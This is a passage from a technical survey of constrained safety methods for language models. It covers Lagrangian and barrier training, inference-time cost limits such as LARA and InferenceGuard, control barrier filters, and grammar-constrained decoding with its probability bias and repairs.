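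In its basic form, the error bound is uninformative for the paper's own experiment, which used 768 features and about 74,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. The bound contains the factor $e^{2B}$, where $B$ limits the norm of the fitted parameter vectors. The larger of the two vectors had a norm of about 116, and with $B = 116$ the factor is about $10^{100}$. The bound then reduces to the trivial statement that no score is off by more than 232, while the average scores ranged from −1.9 to −0.6. The average shortfall fell from 0.2394 to 0.0006, but this was measured by the same learned scores that the algorithm had optimized, and the policy only chose between two given answers per prompt. The step sizes were set by a heuristic that the theorem does not cover.

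### Keeping every intermediate model within the limit

A theorem about the final model allows any number of violations on the way there. Chen and colleagues require every policy that runs during training to meet the limit, including the slightly altered copies that their method uses to measure gradients. They maximize the reward plus a logarithmic barrier,

$$V_r(\theta) + \eta \log m(\theta),$$

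where $V_r$ is the expected helpfulness, $m$ is the margin by which the model meets the limit and $\eta$ is a small weight. As the margin shrinks from 1 to 0.01, the force that pushes the model back from the limit grows a hundredfold. Each round has three parts:

1. People judge whether sampled answers are safe. From these labels the algorithm estimates the margin and then works with a pessimistic value for it.
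2. It changes the model's parameters slightly in random directions and generates answers with the same random seeds as before. People compare the old and new answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, which shows how each change affects both.
3. It updates the model with a step short enough that the margin loses at most half its size.

With high probability, all the models stay within the limit. The theorem assumes that the starting model is known to meet the limit with some margin, that policies change smoothly with their parameters, and that some direction increases the margin whenever it gets small. "Safe" here still means safe on average.

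The number of human judgments required grows as $\varepsilon^{-8} + d^5\varepsilon^{-7}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error and $d$ is the number of trainable parameters. Halving the error multiplies the first term by 256, and doubling the number of parameters multiplies the second by 32. Chen and colleagues therefore froze a language model with three billion parameters and trained an adapter with eight. Simulated evaluators, based on the Safe RLHF scoring models, supplied more than 100 million judgments per run.

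| Method | Models over the limit | Worst margin | Helpfulness at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier | 0% | +0.025 | 2.74 |
| Primal-dual baseline | 43.5% | −0.51 | 2.94 |

The baseline is one of the two methods that Liu, Kline and Wei proposed. Helpfulness started at 2.39, and the baseline's models that met the limit averaged 2.86, so a developer who picked one of them after training would get a better model than the barrier method produced. This is reasonable if only paid annotators see the unsafe drafts. If the model sends real emails or moves money during training, violations cause harm before anyone can select a checkpoint.

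### Conversations with many turns

Once a user or a tool replies, the transitions are no longer known, and a single-turn theorem doesn't apply. Liu, Kline and Wei model the interaction as a CMDP with no fixed end. The state is the conversation so far, the action is the model's next contribution, and later turns count for less. People compare segments of conversation and judge whether individual segments are harmless, so the method needs no reward or cost model.

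For the faster of their two algorithms, the error in reward and in the constraint, again averaged over all training rounds, is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + L\sqrt{\frac{\log M}{M}} + \frac{\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of rounds, $M$ the number of evaluators per question, $H$ the length at which the method cuts off a conversation, and $L$ a constant for how sharply human choices respond to differences. The last term is the error from this cutoff. It is 0.002 for the values in the paper's experiment, $H = 80$ and $\gamma = 0.9$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ it would be 45, out of a largest possible total of 100.

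This algorithm has a separate parameter for each combination of state and action, and in every round it starts a conversation from each combination. This was feasible for the random test problem, which has ten states and four actions, but is infeasible for a language model, where every possible conversation history is a state. The other algorithm needs fewer comparisons per round, but the first term of its bound is larger, at $d/T^{1/4}$, where $d$ is the number of combinations. Ignoring constants, reducing this term to 0.1 takes about 26 billion rounds for the test problem, compared with 100 for the faster algorithm.

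### Good for design, weak as assurance

The theory is still useful to people who build these systems. Because of strong duality, they can handle a constraint by adjusting one number, the multiplier. If it keeps growing, that suggests the limit may be unattainable. According to the error analysis, money is better spent on safety labels than on more helpfulness comparisons. The difference between the average and last models is a reason to test the checkpoint that will be deployed. None of this advice depends on the exact constants in the bounds.

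The theorems discussed here do not justify calling the trained model "guaranteed". No one has verified all the conditions of any of them for a model with billions of parameters, and the bounds that can be evaluated are often vacuous. Even a perfect bound would limit only an average. A held-out test such as the one by Chittepu and colleagues gives firmer assurance about the average learned cost, because it applies to the finished model and needs no assumptions about convexity or convergence during training.

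| Assumption | What the theorem provides | Status for language models | Available repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete answer per prompt | Expected cost is linear in the policy | Holds until a user or tool replies | Model the conversation as a multi-step CMDP |
| Any policy is possible, and one is strictly below the limit | Strong duality and a finite multiplier | The second part is plausible for average cost; the first is false for a network | Check the slack on data and cap the multiplier |
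| The network can imitate the ideal policy | Small loss of reward and small violation | Unknown | Add an approximation term to the bound |
| A random draw from all training rounds goes into use | Average cost close to the limit | Developers deploy one model | Optimistic updates, smaller steps, a test of the final model |
| Small score errors on every relevant response | Violation limited by the estimation error | Unverified, with bounds too large to use | Tighten the limit and collect labels on new answers |
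| Safe starting model and reliable margin estimates | Every model in training meets the average limit | Tested with eight trainable parameters | Train very few parameters, or select a checkpoint if unsafe drafts do no harm |
| A separate parameter for each state and action | Convergence on average over long interactions | Tested with ten states | None yet at the scale of a language model |

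## Enforcing a cost limit while text is generated

A developer can also enforce the cost limit while the model generates text, without changing the model's weights. This avoids the risk that training ends with a model that violates the limit, and the developer can change the limit without retraining, but every answer takes more computation.

### One multiplier, calibrated in advance

Lagrangian reward augmentation (LARA) comes from some of the researchers behind HC-RLHF and RAD. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* addresses the same problem as one-shot alignment, with a fixed reward model $r$, a fixed cost model $c$, a limit $\tau$ on the expected cost and a KL penalty of weight $\beta$. Strong duality again reduces the problem to finding one number, the $\lambda \ge 0$ that minimizes $g(\lambda) + \lambda\tau$, where $g$ is the earlier dual function for a limit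 of zero. LARA passes this multiplier to a decoder, the procedure that picks the output, instead of using it to train the language model as one-shot alignment does.

1. The frozen model writes several answers to each prompt in a small calibration set, and the two scoring models score them.
2. For a trial value of $\lambda$, each answer gets the weight $\exp((r-\lambda c)/\beta)$. The weighted average cost estimates what the ideal policy for that $\lambda$ would incur.
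3. If this cost exceeds $\tau$, $\lambda$ has to rise, and otherwise it can fall, so a binary search finds the right value. All trials reuse the same scored answers.
4. An existing decoder then uses $r - \lambda c$ in place of the reward.

With best-of-$N$ sampling, the simplest decoder, the multiplier does not always solve the constrained problem, although LARA's developers claim it does. The calibration assumes a policy that samples answers in proportion to their weights, while best-of-$N$ always takes the answer with the top score. In the earlier three-answer example, the multiplier of 0.66 gives the harmful answer A an adjusted score of 1.34 and answer B a score of 1.33. Best-of-20 therefore returns A whenever it appears among the 20 samples, which happens 99.97 percent of the time, so the expected cost is almost 1 instead of 0.

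Over many prompts with varied answers, such jumps largely cancel out. For a Llama model with three billion parameters and best-of-20 sampling, the measured costs stayed close to the limits:

| Limit $\tau$ | Multiplier | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | None: infeasible | – |

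At a limit of −3.50, the sampler already met the limit without a penalty, but the calibration still returned a small one, which erred on the safe side in this case. The multiplier rises sharply near −4.50 because the frozen model rarely writes answers with a lower cost, and a decoder can only select from answers the model generates. The cost model learned only from rankings, so its scores have no absolute meaning. The main experiments used a limit of −4 for Llama and 0.8 for a Qwen model, based on the cost of each model's answers before any limit was applied.

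A theorem bounds the error in the multiplier, but the bound grows exponentially with the range of the scores divided by $\beta$. Even with scores between −1 and 1, a multiplier of at most 2 and $\beta = 1$, it takes about 670 billion answers per prompt to bring the bound's sampling term for the cost below 0.1, so the table is better evidence that calibration works.

Best-of-$N$ with the calibrated multiplier was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless on 1,024 BeaverTails prompts, as scored by the Safe RLHF project's models. Safe RLHF did best. When GPT-4o-mini judged the answers instead, the multiplier made almost no difference. LARA's developers attribute this to the judge, whose helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate scoring models. This explanation is plausible, but the penalty may also have improved the cost score more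 than it reduced harm.

Other decoders add the adjusted reward token by token. With them, LARA is only a heuristic, because the exact probability of the next token depends on every possible way of finishing the answer. In the same test, all three token-level decoders were less helpful than the starting model. One of them, ARGS, scores unfinished answers with a reward model trained on complete ones. CD-Q, which learns to predict the final score from an unfinished answer, did better than the other two.

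### Putting the remaining budget into the state

LARA limits an average, so safe answers can still compensate for harmful ones. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, set a budget for each answer instead. Their method, InferenceGuard, gives every token a safety cost $c_t \ge 0$ and tracks what remains of the budget $d$:

$$z_0 = d, \qquad z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}.$$

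With a budget of 10 and no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), successive costs of 4, 0 and 7 leave 6, 6 and −1. The method adds the remaining budget, $z_t$, to the state and drops the constraint. An answer keeps its ordinary task cost, the negative of its reward, as long as $z_t$ is positive, and gets an infinite cost once the budget is gone. The text so far already determines $z_t$, but including it in the state means a learned model doesn't have to reconstruct it.

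The theorem states that if an optimal policy for this new problem has a finite expected cost, it keeps every answer within the budget with probability one and is the best policy that does so. If answers over the budget had any positive probability, their infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite.

Several assumptions support this result:

- Safety costs are never negative, so a later token can't win back budget. Signed scores like those of the Safe RLHF cost model need clipping or shifting first.
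- The task cost is bounded and non-negative, and the costs and transitions satisfy mild continuity conditions.
- The model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes from the text, carry enough information to determine the costs and the next state.
- A policy with finite cost exists.

The last assumption is easier to meet than it looks. Appending a token has no random outcome, so each prompt needs only one possible answer within the budget, and a refusal may be enough. The theorem doesn't cover the harder problem of finding a good answer within the budget.

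InferenceGuard searches for an answer within the cost limit using beam search, which extends many partial answers in parallel and keeps the best. It samples up to 512 continuations of 32 tokens, keeps a quarter of them and repeats. If the cost model can't score unfinished text, a small critic network takes the hidden states and the remaining budget as input. One part of the critic predicts whether any budget will be left at the end, and the other predicts the final task cost. Ji and colleagues trained the critic on five sampled answers to each training prompt from PKU-SafeRLHF. InferenceGuard gives answers that exceed the budget a large finite penalty instead of an infinite one.

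If every continuation gets the penalty, the algorithm samples again, avoiding tokens that appeared at the same position in the failed attempts. The experiments allowed two rounds. After the last round, the search continues with the continuations it has, whether or not they are acceptable.

This exception matters in practice, since only 91.04 percent of Alpaca-7B's answers stayed within a budget of 10. The rate was 100 percent for Beaver-7B-v3, which had already been trained for safety with Safe RLHF. InferenceGuard had the highest safety rate on both models, but the competing methods that weighed reward against cost all used a multiplier of 5 and might have done better with a calibrated value.

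How strict the budget is depends on how costs accumulate. If an answer's whole cost came at the last token, a score of 5 would fit the budget, although a score of 5 on the Safe RLHF scale means an annotator would almost certainly call the answer harmful.

### Borrowing a barrier from control engineering

Control engineers keep cars and robots out of dangerous states with a control barrier function, a function $h$ that is non-negative in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. In discrete time, the controller may only choose actions that satisfy

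$$h(x_{k+1}) \ge \gamma\,h(x_k), \qquad 0 \le \gamma \le 1,$$

where $\gamma$ is now a setting of the filter. If $h$ starts at 0.8 and $\gamma$ is 0.5, it may fall to 0.4 and then to 0.2, but never below zero. The controller needs a model of the car's motion to predict $h$, and every safe state must offer at least one permitted action. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers the construction of a function with this property the main challenge, since using one is comparatively easy.

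*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applied the condition to text. This requires a learned classifier to predict how each new token affects safety, but no model of motion. The filter appends each candidate token in turn, from the most to the least probable, and uses the classifier to compute the new value of $h$. It collects 30 tokens that satisfy the inequality, sets the probability of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities.

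*Control Barrier Function for Aligning Large Language Models* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2025), a later version of the work, proves that rescaling the probabilities of all permitted tokens by the same factor changes the model's next-token distribution as little as possible, measured by KL divergence. If the permitted tokens had a total probability of 80 percent, the divergence is $-\ln 0.8$, or 0.22 nats. The result holds for each token separately, not for the finished text.

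Their test used positive sentiment rather than harm. The classifier's $h$ was the probability that a text was positive minus the probability that it was neutral or the probability that it was negative, whichever was larger. Llama 3 continued 50 Reddit openings that the classifier rated positive, and GPT-5-mini scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Filter | Blocked tokens per text | Naturalness | Positiveness | Seconds per token |
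|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.375 | 0.242 | 0.114 |
| $\gamma = 0$ | 368 | 0.358 | 0.368 | 0.141 |
| $\gamma = 0.2$ | 299 | 0.333 | 0.356 | 0.135 |
| $\gamma = 0.4$ | 469 | 0.364 | 0.363 | 0.137 |
| $\gamma = 1$ | 10,500 | 0.324 | 0.660 | 0.548 |

With $\gamma = 0$, the filter blocks only tokens that make the text non-positive. A stricter filter can block fewer tokens overall because it keeps the text away from the boundary. This happened in the 2024 experiment and here at $\gamma = 0.2$, but not at $\gamma = 0.4$. With $\gamma = 1$, the score is never allowed to fall, and one sample degenerated into cheerful hashtags. The filter kept the classifier's score non-negative throughout, but the independent judge's ratings improved only modestly at the lower settings.

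The classifier was trained on whole texts, so it can misjudge an unfinished sentence. Miyaoka and Inoue give the example "You are clumsy, but you have high aspirations!", which a token-by-token filter may stop before the compliment. Their second algorithm therefore checks the score after every three tokens. With two candidate sequences per step, it never produced non-positive text, while a method that takes the better of two candidates produced non-positive text 30 percent of the time.

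Neither algorithm guarantees that a permitted token exists. The filter checks only one or three steps ahead, whereas a classical shield searches backwards from the unsafe states to rule out dead ends. *Stopping LLMs from Going Rogue* proves that almost any function can serve as a barrier if one controls just the first token. But this result applies to a continuous-time model of a language model, and a real vocabulary is finite.

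Among newer methods, *BarrierSteer* (2026) adjusts hidden states during generation to keep them in a region that learned classifiers label as safe. *RBCBF* goes back to an earlier point in the text, because under hostile prompts a correction at the current token often comes too late.

### Computation, access and failed searches

| | LARA with best-of-20 | InferenceGuard | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|---|
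| Access to the language model | Complete answers | Control of sampling, and hidden states for the critic | Next-token probabilities |
| Scoring models | Reward and cost | Reward and cost, with an optional critic | One text classifier |
| Work for a 128-token answer | 2,560 sampled tokens | About 65,000 sampled tokens, or twice that with retries | At least 3,840 texts to classify |
| If nothing is acceptable | Returns the answer with the best adjusted score | Continues with rejected text | Has no rule for stopping |

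The figures for InferenceGuard are for its larger setting of 512 continuations. LARA is the only one of the three that works with a model behind an ordinary commercial interface, as long as the developer can request several answers. The barrier filter generates the least text, but it calls its classifier for every candidate token, and the number of calls rises steeply when few tokens pass.

None of the three falls back on a fixed refusal, although this would be simple to add. The system would check the cost of the final answer and send the refusal whenever that cost exceeded the limit. If the refusal's own cost is within the limit, every response would meet the limit, and neither a critic nor a theorem would be needed. The assistant would be less useful whenever the search failed.

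### Certainty about a score

Such a fallback would make the guarantee hold in practice, but only for the learned cost. "Almost surely" refers to the randomness of sampling. It does not cover the cost model's errors, because the model gives the same answer the same score on every run. InferenceGuard's safety rates have the same limitation, because the search and the evaluation used the same cost model.

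On hostile prompts, a system can meet its cost limit every time, as measured by the cost model, and still return mostly harmful answers. Suppose that 99 percent of a model's answers to such a prompt are harmful, and that the cost model rejects 98 percent of the harmful answers and none of the safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, 198 harmful and 100 safe ones pass. If the system samples until an answer passes, about two thirds of the answers it returns are harmful. More sampling makes it more likely that some answer passes but doesn't change that share. Choosing the passing answer with the highest reward can increase it.

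## Masking tokens with grammars and automata

Format can be tested exactly, unlike harm, which has to be estimated with learned scores because nobody can specify an exact test for it. A parser can determine whether a text is a well-formed tool call, and it can detect an error before the text is complete. Grammar-constrained decoding uses such a parser to block every token that would make the output invalid, so it is the token-level method most similar to a classical shield.

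### From a schema to a mask

The developer describes the permitted outputs with a grammar (a set of rules for building strings) or a schema (a list of a record's fields and their types). Many tool calls use JSON, a text format for such records. For the assistant that sends money, a valid call might be `{"to": "Anna Bell", "amount": 300}`.

Software first compiles the rules into a recognizer. A finite automaton is enough for a flat record like this one. Brackets nested to any depth require a pushdown automaton, which has a stack to remember what is still open. Generation then repeats four steps:

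1. The recognizer reads the latest token and updates its state.
2. It finds the set $A_t$ of tokens after which some continuation still yields a valid string. The end-of-text token belongs to this set only if the text is already a complete valid string.
3. The decoder sets the probability of all other tokens to zero and divides the rest by their total, $\alpha_t$:

$$q(v \mid y_{<t}) = \frac{p(v \mid y_{<t})}{\alpha_t} \ \text{ for } v \in A_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \sum_{v \in A_t} p(v \mid y_{<t}).$$

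4. It samples a token from $q$ and appends it.

Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that any output the model finishes under this masking belongs to the grammar's language, the set of strings that the rules allow. This is because every permitted token leaves at least one way to complete a valid string, and the model can stop only when the string is valid.

The prefixes with a valid continuation correspond to the winning region of a shield, but this game has no opponent because appending a token has only one outcome. A recognizer that checked only whether the text had broken a rule so far could let generation reach a point where no token is permitted.

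The model's tokens do not line up with the grammar's symbols. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example `(bvand s t)`, an expression in a language for operations on bits. If the model writes "b" and "v" as separate tokens, the parser has still received only the opening bracket, but the lexer, which assembles characters into symbols, has already narrowed the operator to `bvand`, `bvlshr` or `bvor`. The mask therefore has to use both the parser's state and the lexer's.

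A token can also span two symbols. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (Li, Rahili and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of the token `({`, which ends one segment of a program and begins the next. Checking only its first character could let an invalid second character through. The paper's remedy, token healing, removes the token, keeps the part that fits and requires the next token to start with that part. The model may pick `({` again, but only if the brace fits the new segment.

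### Outputs that never end

The guarantee doesn't cover outputs that the system cuts off. An ordinary mask can keep a valid ending possible, which is a safety property, but it cannot ensure that the model reaches one, which is a liveness property. *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that opens one brace after another until it hits the length limit. Each brace is permissible, but the resulting text is invalid.

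This happens in deployed systems. FriendliAI (2026), a model-hosting company, showed Gemma 4 31B filling its output with newlines, which the JSON grammar allowed, instead of completing the record. In a comment reproduced by the developer Simon Willison, OpenAI's Ted Sanders described similar loops and called such failures rarer but more catastrophic. Accordingly, OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) promises valid output only if the model neither refuses nor is cut off.

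A deadline turns this liveness property into a safety property, as it did for the drone. Dang and colleagues search backwards from the automaton's accepting states and record which states can reach one in exactly one token, two tokens and so on. During generation, the mask permits a token only if the remaining budget would still allow a valid ending. Every output is then valid by the time the budget runs out, provided a finite automaton can express the constraint. The content may still be wrong. For example, if the budget runs out in the middle of an amount, the mask could force the record to close at 300 when the model was about to write 3000.

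### What a mask costs

Masking adds little time with a suitable grammar. On grammars for bit operations, Özgü and colleagues found that Mistral-7B averaged 3.40 seconds per output without a mask and 2.97 seconds with one. The masked outputs were probably shorter, since a mask can only add work per token.

How a developer writes the grammar can matter more. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that both allow every string of the letters a and b. One builds a string by adding one letter at a time, and the other by joining two shorter strings. They produce identical masks, but the second allows many ways to build the same string. An engine that records every way adds $t(t-1)/2$ alternatives at letter $t$, or about half a million at letter 1,000. Only engines that preserve every parse do this extra work, and masking does not require it.

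Engines also save time by compiling the grammar in advance. As Sanders noted, this makes the first request with a new schema slow. That is a drawback when rules change while an agent works. Under the daily cap on transfers, for example, the permitted amount shrinks after every payment, so enforcing the cap with a mask requires an updated grammar for each call. Li, Rahili and Zhao had a similar problem, because their constraint changes with every segment of a program. They sample a token, check it, and try another only if it fails. This was more than three times as fast as compiling a complete mask for each segment.

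### A valid call to the wrong recipient

Commercial services offer this guarantee for tool calls. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes a strict mode that uses grammar-constrained sampling to make a call's arguments match the tool's schema. For a transfer, the schema might require text in the recipient field and a number in the amount field. A transfer of 300 euros would satisfy this schema whether it went to the landlord or a thief, because the mask doesn't check whether the invoice was genuine or whether the user approved the payment.

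A developer can tighten the grammar, for instance by listing the approved recipients, but the list cannot show which of them the user meant. Some agent systems, including Agent-C and MENTOR, constrain generation to enforce rules about behaviour as well as format. However, a tighter mask introduces a risk that a blocking gate does not have.

Suppose the user wants to pay Anna Berg, who is not on the list of approved recipients. The model assigns a probability of 90 percent to "Anna Berg", 9 percent to "Carl Dorn" and 1 percent to "Anna Bell", and the last two are approved. A gate would block the transfer to Anna Berg. The mask permits the token "Anna", because an approved name starts with it, then blocks "Berg" and leaves only "Bell". Anna Bell therefore receives the money 91 percent of the time, although the model gave her name the lowest probability of the three. Similarly, a forced format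 can prevent the model from refusing if the grammar has no valid way to decline.

Richer constraints can guarantee more than a correct format. An ordinary context-free grammar cannot check whether a program uses only variables it has defined. Li, Rahili and Zhao's parser tracks the variables in scope and their types and inserts them into small grammars for each part of the program. It works for a simplified, strictly typed version of the programming language Lua. The researchers prove that, with further restrictions on the available functions, the generated programs also run without errors. They used the method to generate new mechanics for a video game. These guarantees do not cover whether a program does what the user wanted.

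### How masking distorts probabilities

The payment to Anna Bell is an instance of a general bias, which is easy to calculate in a smaller example from Park and colleagues. A model writes five bits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The grammar allows 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1. All 17 valid strings are equally likely under the model, so each should have a probability of 1/17 once the invalid strings are excluded.

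Masking gives a different result. The first bit can be 0 or 1, so the model writes 0 half the time. After a 0, the mask forces four more zeros, so 00000 appears with probability 1/2. Each of the other 16 strings has a probability of only 1/32.

The correct probabilities depend on what can still go wrong later. Let $h(y)$ be the probability that the unmasked model, continuing from the prefix $y$, produces a valid string. By Bayes' rule, the next token $v$ should have the probability

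$$p(v \mid y, \text{valid}) = p(v \mid y)\,\frac{h(yv)}{h(y)}.$$

Here $h(0) = 1/16$, because four more bits must all be zero, while $h(1) = 1$. At the start, $h$ is 17/32, so the first bit should be 0 with probability $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac1{16} \,/\, \tfrac{17}{32} = 1/17$. A mask depends only on whether $h$ is zero. Alpay and Senturk prove that masking gives the correct distribution at a given step exactly when $h$ is the same for all permitted tokens.

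Masking divides the probability of every permitted token by $\alpha_t$, the total probability the model assigned to those tokens. The masked distribution at each step therefore has a KL divergence of $\ln(1/\alpha_t)$ from the model's original distribution, as in the barrier filter of Miyaoka and Inoue.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) calls the sum of these divergences over an output a projection tax. In the five-bit example, the first step adds nothing to the tax, and each forced zero adds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. Half of the outputs contain four forced zeros, so the average tax is 1.39 nats.

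Some of this distortion is unavoidable, because any distribution over only the valid strings is at least $\ln(32/17) = 0.63$ nats from the model. The correct distribution reaches this minimum, so masking adds about 0.75 nats, even though it makes the smallest possible change at each step.

Masking can therefore remove most of the probability mass at a step without distorting the distribution over valid outputs. If every valid output starts with a brace, forcing the brace leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, even if its negative log-probability is several nats. Bias arises when some permitted tokens lead to much heavier masking later than others.

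*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from code completion. A programmer using version 2.0 of the library PyTorch wants the rank of a matrix. The model gives the function `matrix_rank` a probability of 57.44 percent, but that name no longer works. The correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, is second at 19.21 percent, and `matrix_power`, which does something else, has 0.20 percent. With the mask, `matrix_power` rises to 57.70 percent, because the model has already generated "matrix" when the mask blocks "rank".

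### Restoring the probabilities

The simplest exact method is to sample without a mask and discard invalid outputs. In the five-bit example, this takes about two attempts on average, but with a restrictive grammar almost every attempt may fail. The alternatives differ in how they estimate $h$.

**Learning from failed samples.** Park and colleagues introduced grammar-aligned decoding in 2024, with an algorithm called ASAp. It initially treats every untested prefix as leading to a valid string. When a sample reveals an invalid continuation, the algorithm subtracts the corresponding probability, making later samples less likely to follow prefixes that often fail. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) notes that this works well if a few errors account for most of the invalid probability, but that the number of errors to discover can grow exponentially with length. According to *Constrained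 Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of samples to start converging, far too many for an agent that needs one tool call.

**Backtracking.** AdapTrack revises earlier tokens within a single generation. Suppose it has written 0 as the first of the five bits. On discovering that 01 is invalid, it lowers its estimate of $h(0)$ from 1 to 1/2, which lowers the probability that the first bit should be 0 from 1/2 to 1/3. It therefore keeps the 0 with probability 2/3 and otherwise goes back and writes 1. The next three discoveries lead to further decisions, with probabilities of 3/5, 5/9 and 9/17 of keeping the 0. Altogether,

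$$\frac12 \cdot \frac23 \cdot \frac35 \cdot \frac59 \cdot \frac9{17} = \frac1{17}.$$

In the PyTorch example, the algorithm keeps "matrix" less than 1 percent of the time. Li and colleagues report large relative improvements over masking on two tests built around the problem that AdapTrack solves: up to 360.87 percent on a synthetic test with outdated function names and up to 38.93 percent on real code that uses such functions. On the general programming tests HumanEval and MBPP, the best improvements were 7.84 and 6.42 percent.

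**Estimating $h$ with a simpler model.** Computing $h$ exactly for a language model would require summing over all its possible continuations. Dang and colleagues instead train a hidden Markov model, which is much simpler, to imitate the language model. They combine it with the constraint's automaton to estimate the probability of a valid ending. This estimate guides a search that extends several partial outputs in parallel, reweights them and replaces unpromising ones with copies of better ones. In tests on function calls, sentences with required keywords and database queries, the method approached the correct distribution with significantly fewer parallel outputs than the same search with ordinary masks.

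**Reading the parser's state.** SHIM, by Özgü and colleagues, estimates $h$ from information the masking software already has. They draw 1,000 unmasked outputs for a grammar and label each as valid or invalid. A small model learns to predict validity from the parser state, the lexer state and the candidate token. During generation, SHIM multiplies the probability of each permitted token by the small model's prediction. Since the mask stays in place, a bad prediction can distort the probabilities but cannot make the output invalid.

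The table shows averages over 14 bit-operation grammars. Divergence is measured from the correct distribution, using the valid strings among 1,000 model samples.

| Method | Mean divergence (nats) | Seconds per output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mask | 0.165 | 2.97 |
| ASAp, stopped at 100 samples | 0.351 | 16.62 |
| SHIM, small neural network | 0.035 | 3.64 |
| SHIM, logistic regression | 0.038 | 2.52 |

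The limit of 100 samples puts ASAp at a disadvantage, but it would have been too slow to test without a limit. SHIM did less well on four database queries. Logistic regression beat the mask on three of them and lost on the fourth, the only one that combined several tables.

None of these repairs would have protected the user who wanted to pay Anna Berg. The correct distribution over approved recipients assigns 90 percent probability to Carl Dorn and 10 percent to Anna Bell, so the money would still go to the wrong person every time.

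### Effects on answer quality

Even with the correct probabilities, a rigid format can make answers worse. Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve $3(2x-1) = 81$ with a schema that had room only for the final answer. Under the mask it answered 27, which is the value of $2x-1$, instead of 14. Sampling from the exact distribution over valid outputs would probably not help much, because those outputs contain no intermediate steps.

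To fix this, they have the model first write an unconstrained answer, then generate the structured output under the mask with that draft in its context. The draft supplies the reasoning and makes the required format more probable. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of difficult math problems, for six models from 2024.

| Model size | Free answer | Free answer, schema in prompt | Masked | Draft, then masked |
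|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 24.6 | 20.6 | 6.0 | 19.8 |
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 41.4 | 15.0 | 38.2 |
| 3B | 54.2 | 50.3 | 33.4 | 46.8 |
| 7B | 71.4 | 71.2 | 43.6 | 52.8 |
| 8B | 39.2 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 35.0 |
| 14B | 76.0 | 70.8 | 47.6 | 58.6 |

Describing the schema in the prompt lowers scores by at most about 5 points, whereas enforcing it lowers them by another 9 to 28. Drafting helps every model, but the 14-billion-parameter model recovers only 11 of the 28 points it lost. Drafting takes extra computation, but using that computation to generate repeated masked answers is less effective. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a majority vote over 13 masked answers averaged 73 percent, compared with 78 percent for a single draft.

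Field names also affect the output, because the model reads each name before it writes the value. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (Le, 2026) replaced the field name "steps" with an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all reasoning, and left the rest of the structure unchanged. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 81.27 to 89.08 percent, but that of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 60.50 to 48.45 percent. Renaming a field in a tool's schema may therefore change an agent's decisions without changing what the mask permits in the other fields.

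Training can also adapt a model to its mask. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) has the model generate several valid outputs for each input and rewards those to which a frozen copy of the model assigns a high probability. It computes this probability without the mask because renormalization can give a high probability to an output that would otherwise be very unlikely. A second reward measures how well the frozen copy can reconstruct the input from the output, which discourages generic answers. The method needs no labelled examples, and after training the model generates each output in a single pass.

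Tuccio and colleagues tested models with one, three and eight billion parameters on translating into written sign-language labels, classifying documents and extracting names from text. Training with the combined reward improved on ordinary masked generation in all nine cases, by an average of 9.8 points. But on name extraction, the untrained eight-billion-parameter model scored 85.7 with beam search, while the trained model scored 78.7 without it. Training on the reconstruction reward alone lowered that model's score from 75.2 to 59.7. Changing the grammar also requires retraining, so the method suits a fixed output format better than an agent whose tools and permissions change from task to task.

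## Why shields cannot simply be synthesized for open-ended text actions

A token mask can guarantee the format of a tool call, but whether the call should go ahead depends on earlier calls and on what may happen next. A classical shield accounts for both, so synthesizing one (computing it automatically) would suit the assistant that sends email and money. The obstacle is the input that synthesis requires. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool meant to make shields convenient, but even this tool requires the user to supply a symbolic model of the environment, a formal safety property and the probability with which the shield must enforce it.

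### What synthesis needs

Classical synthesis needs a finite set of actions, states that can be labelled correctly as safe or unsafe, a model of how the environment can respond, and a safe action that is always available.

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, point out that once outputs have a maximum length, an error-free filter exists for any policy, because the forbidden texts form a finite list. But there are about $10^{940}$ texts of 200 tokens, so nobody could write the list. Transfers have a similar problem. With 1,000 recipients and a daily cap of 500 euros for each, the running totals in cents can take about $10^{4{,}699}$ combinations of permitted values, so solving a game over all of them is infeasible. However, because the daily cap (P2) treats each recipient separately, a game can cover one recipient and one day, which takes only about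 50,000 states.

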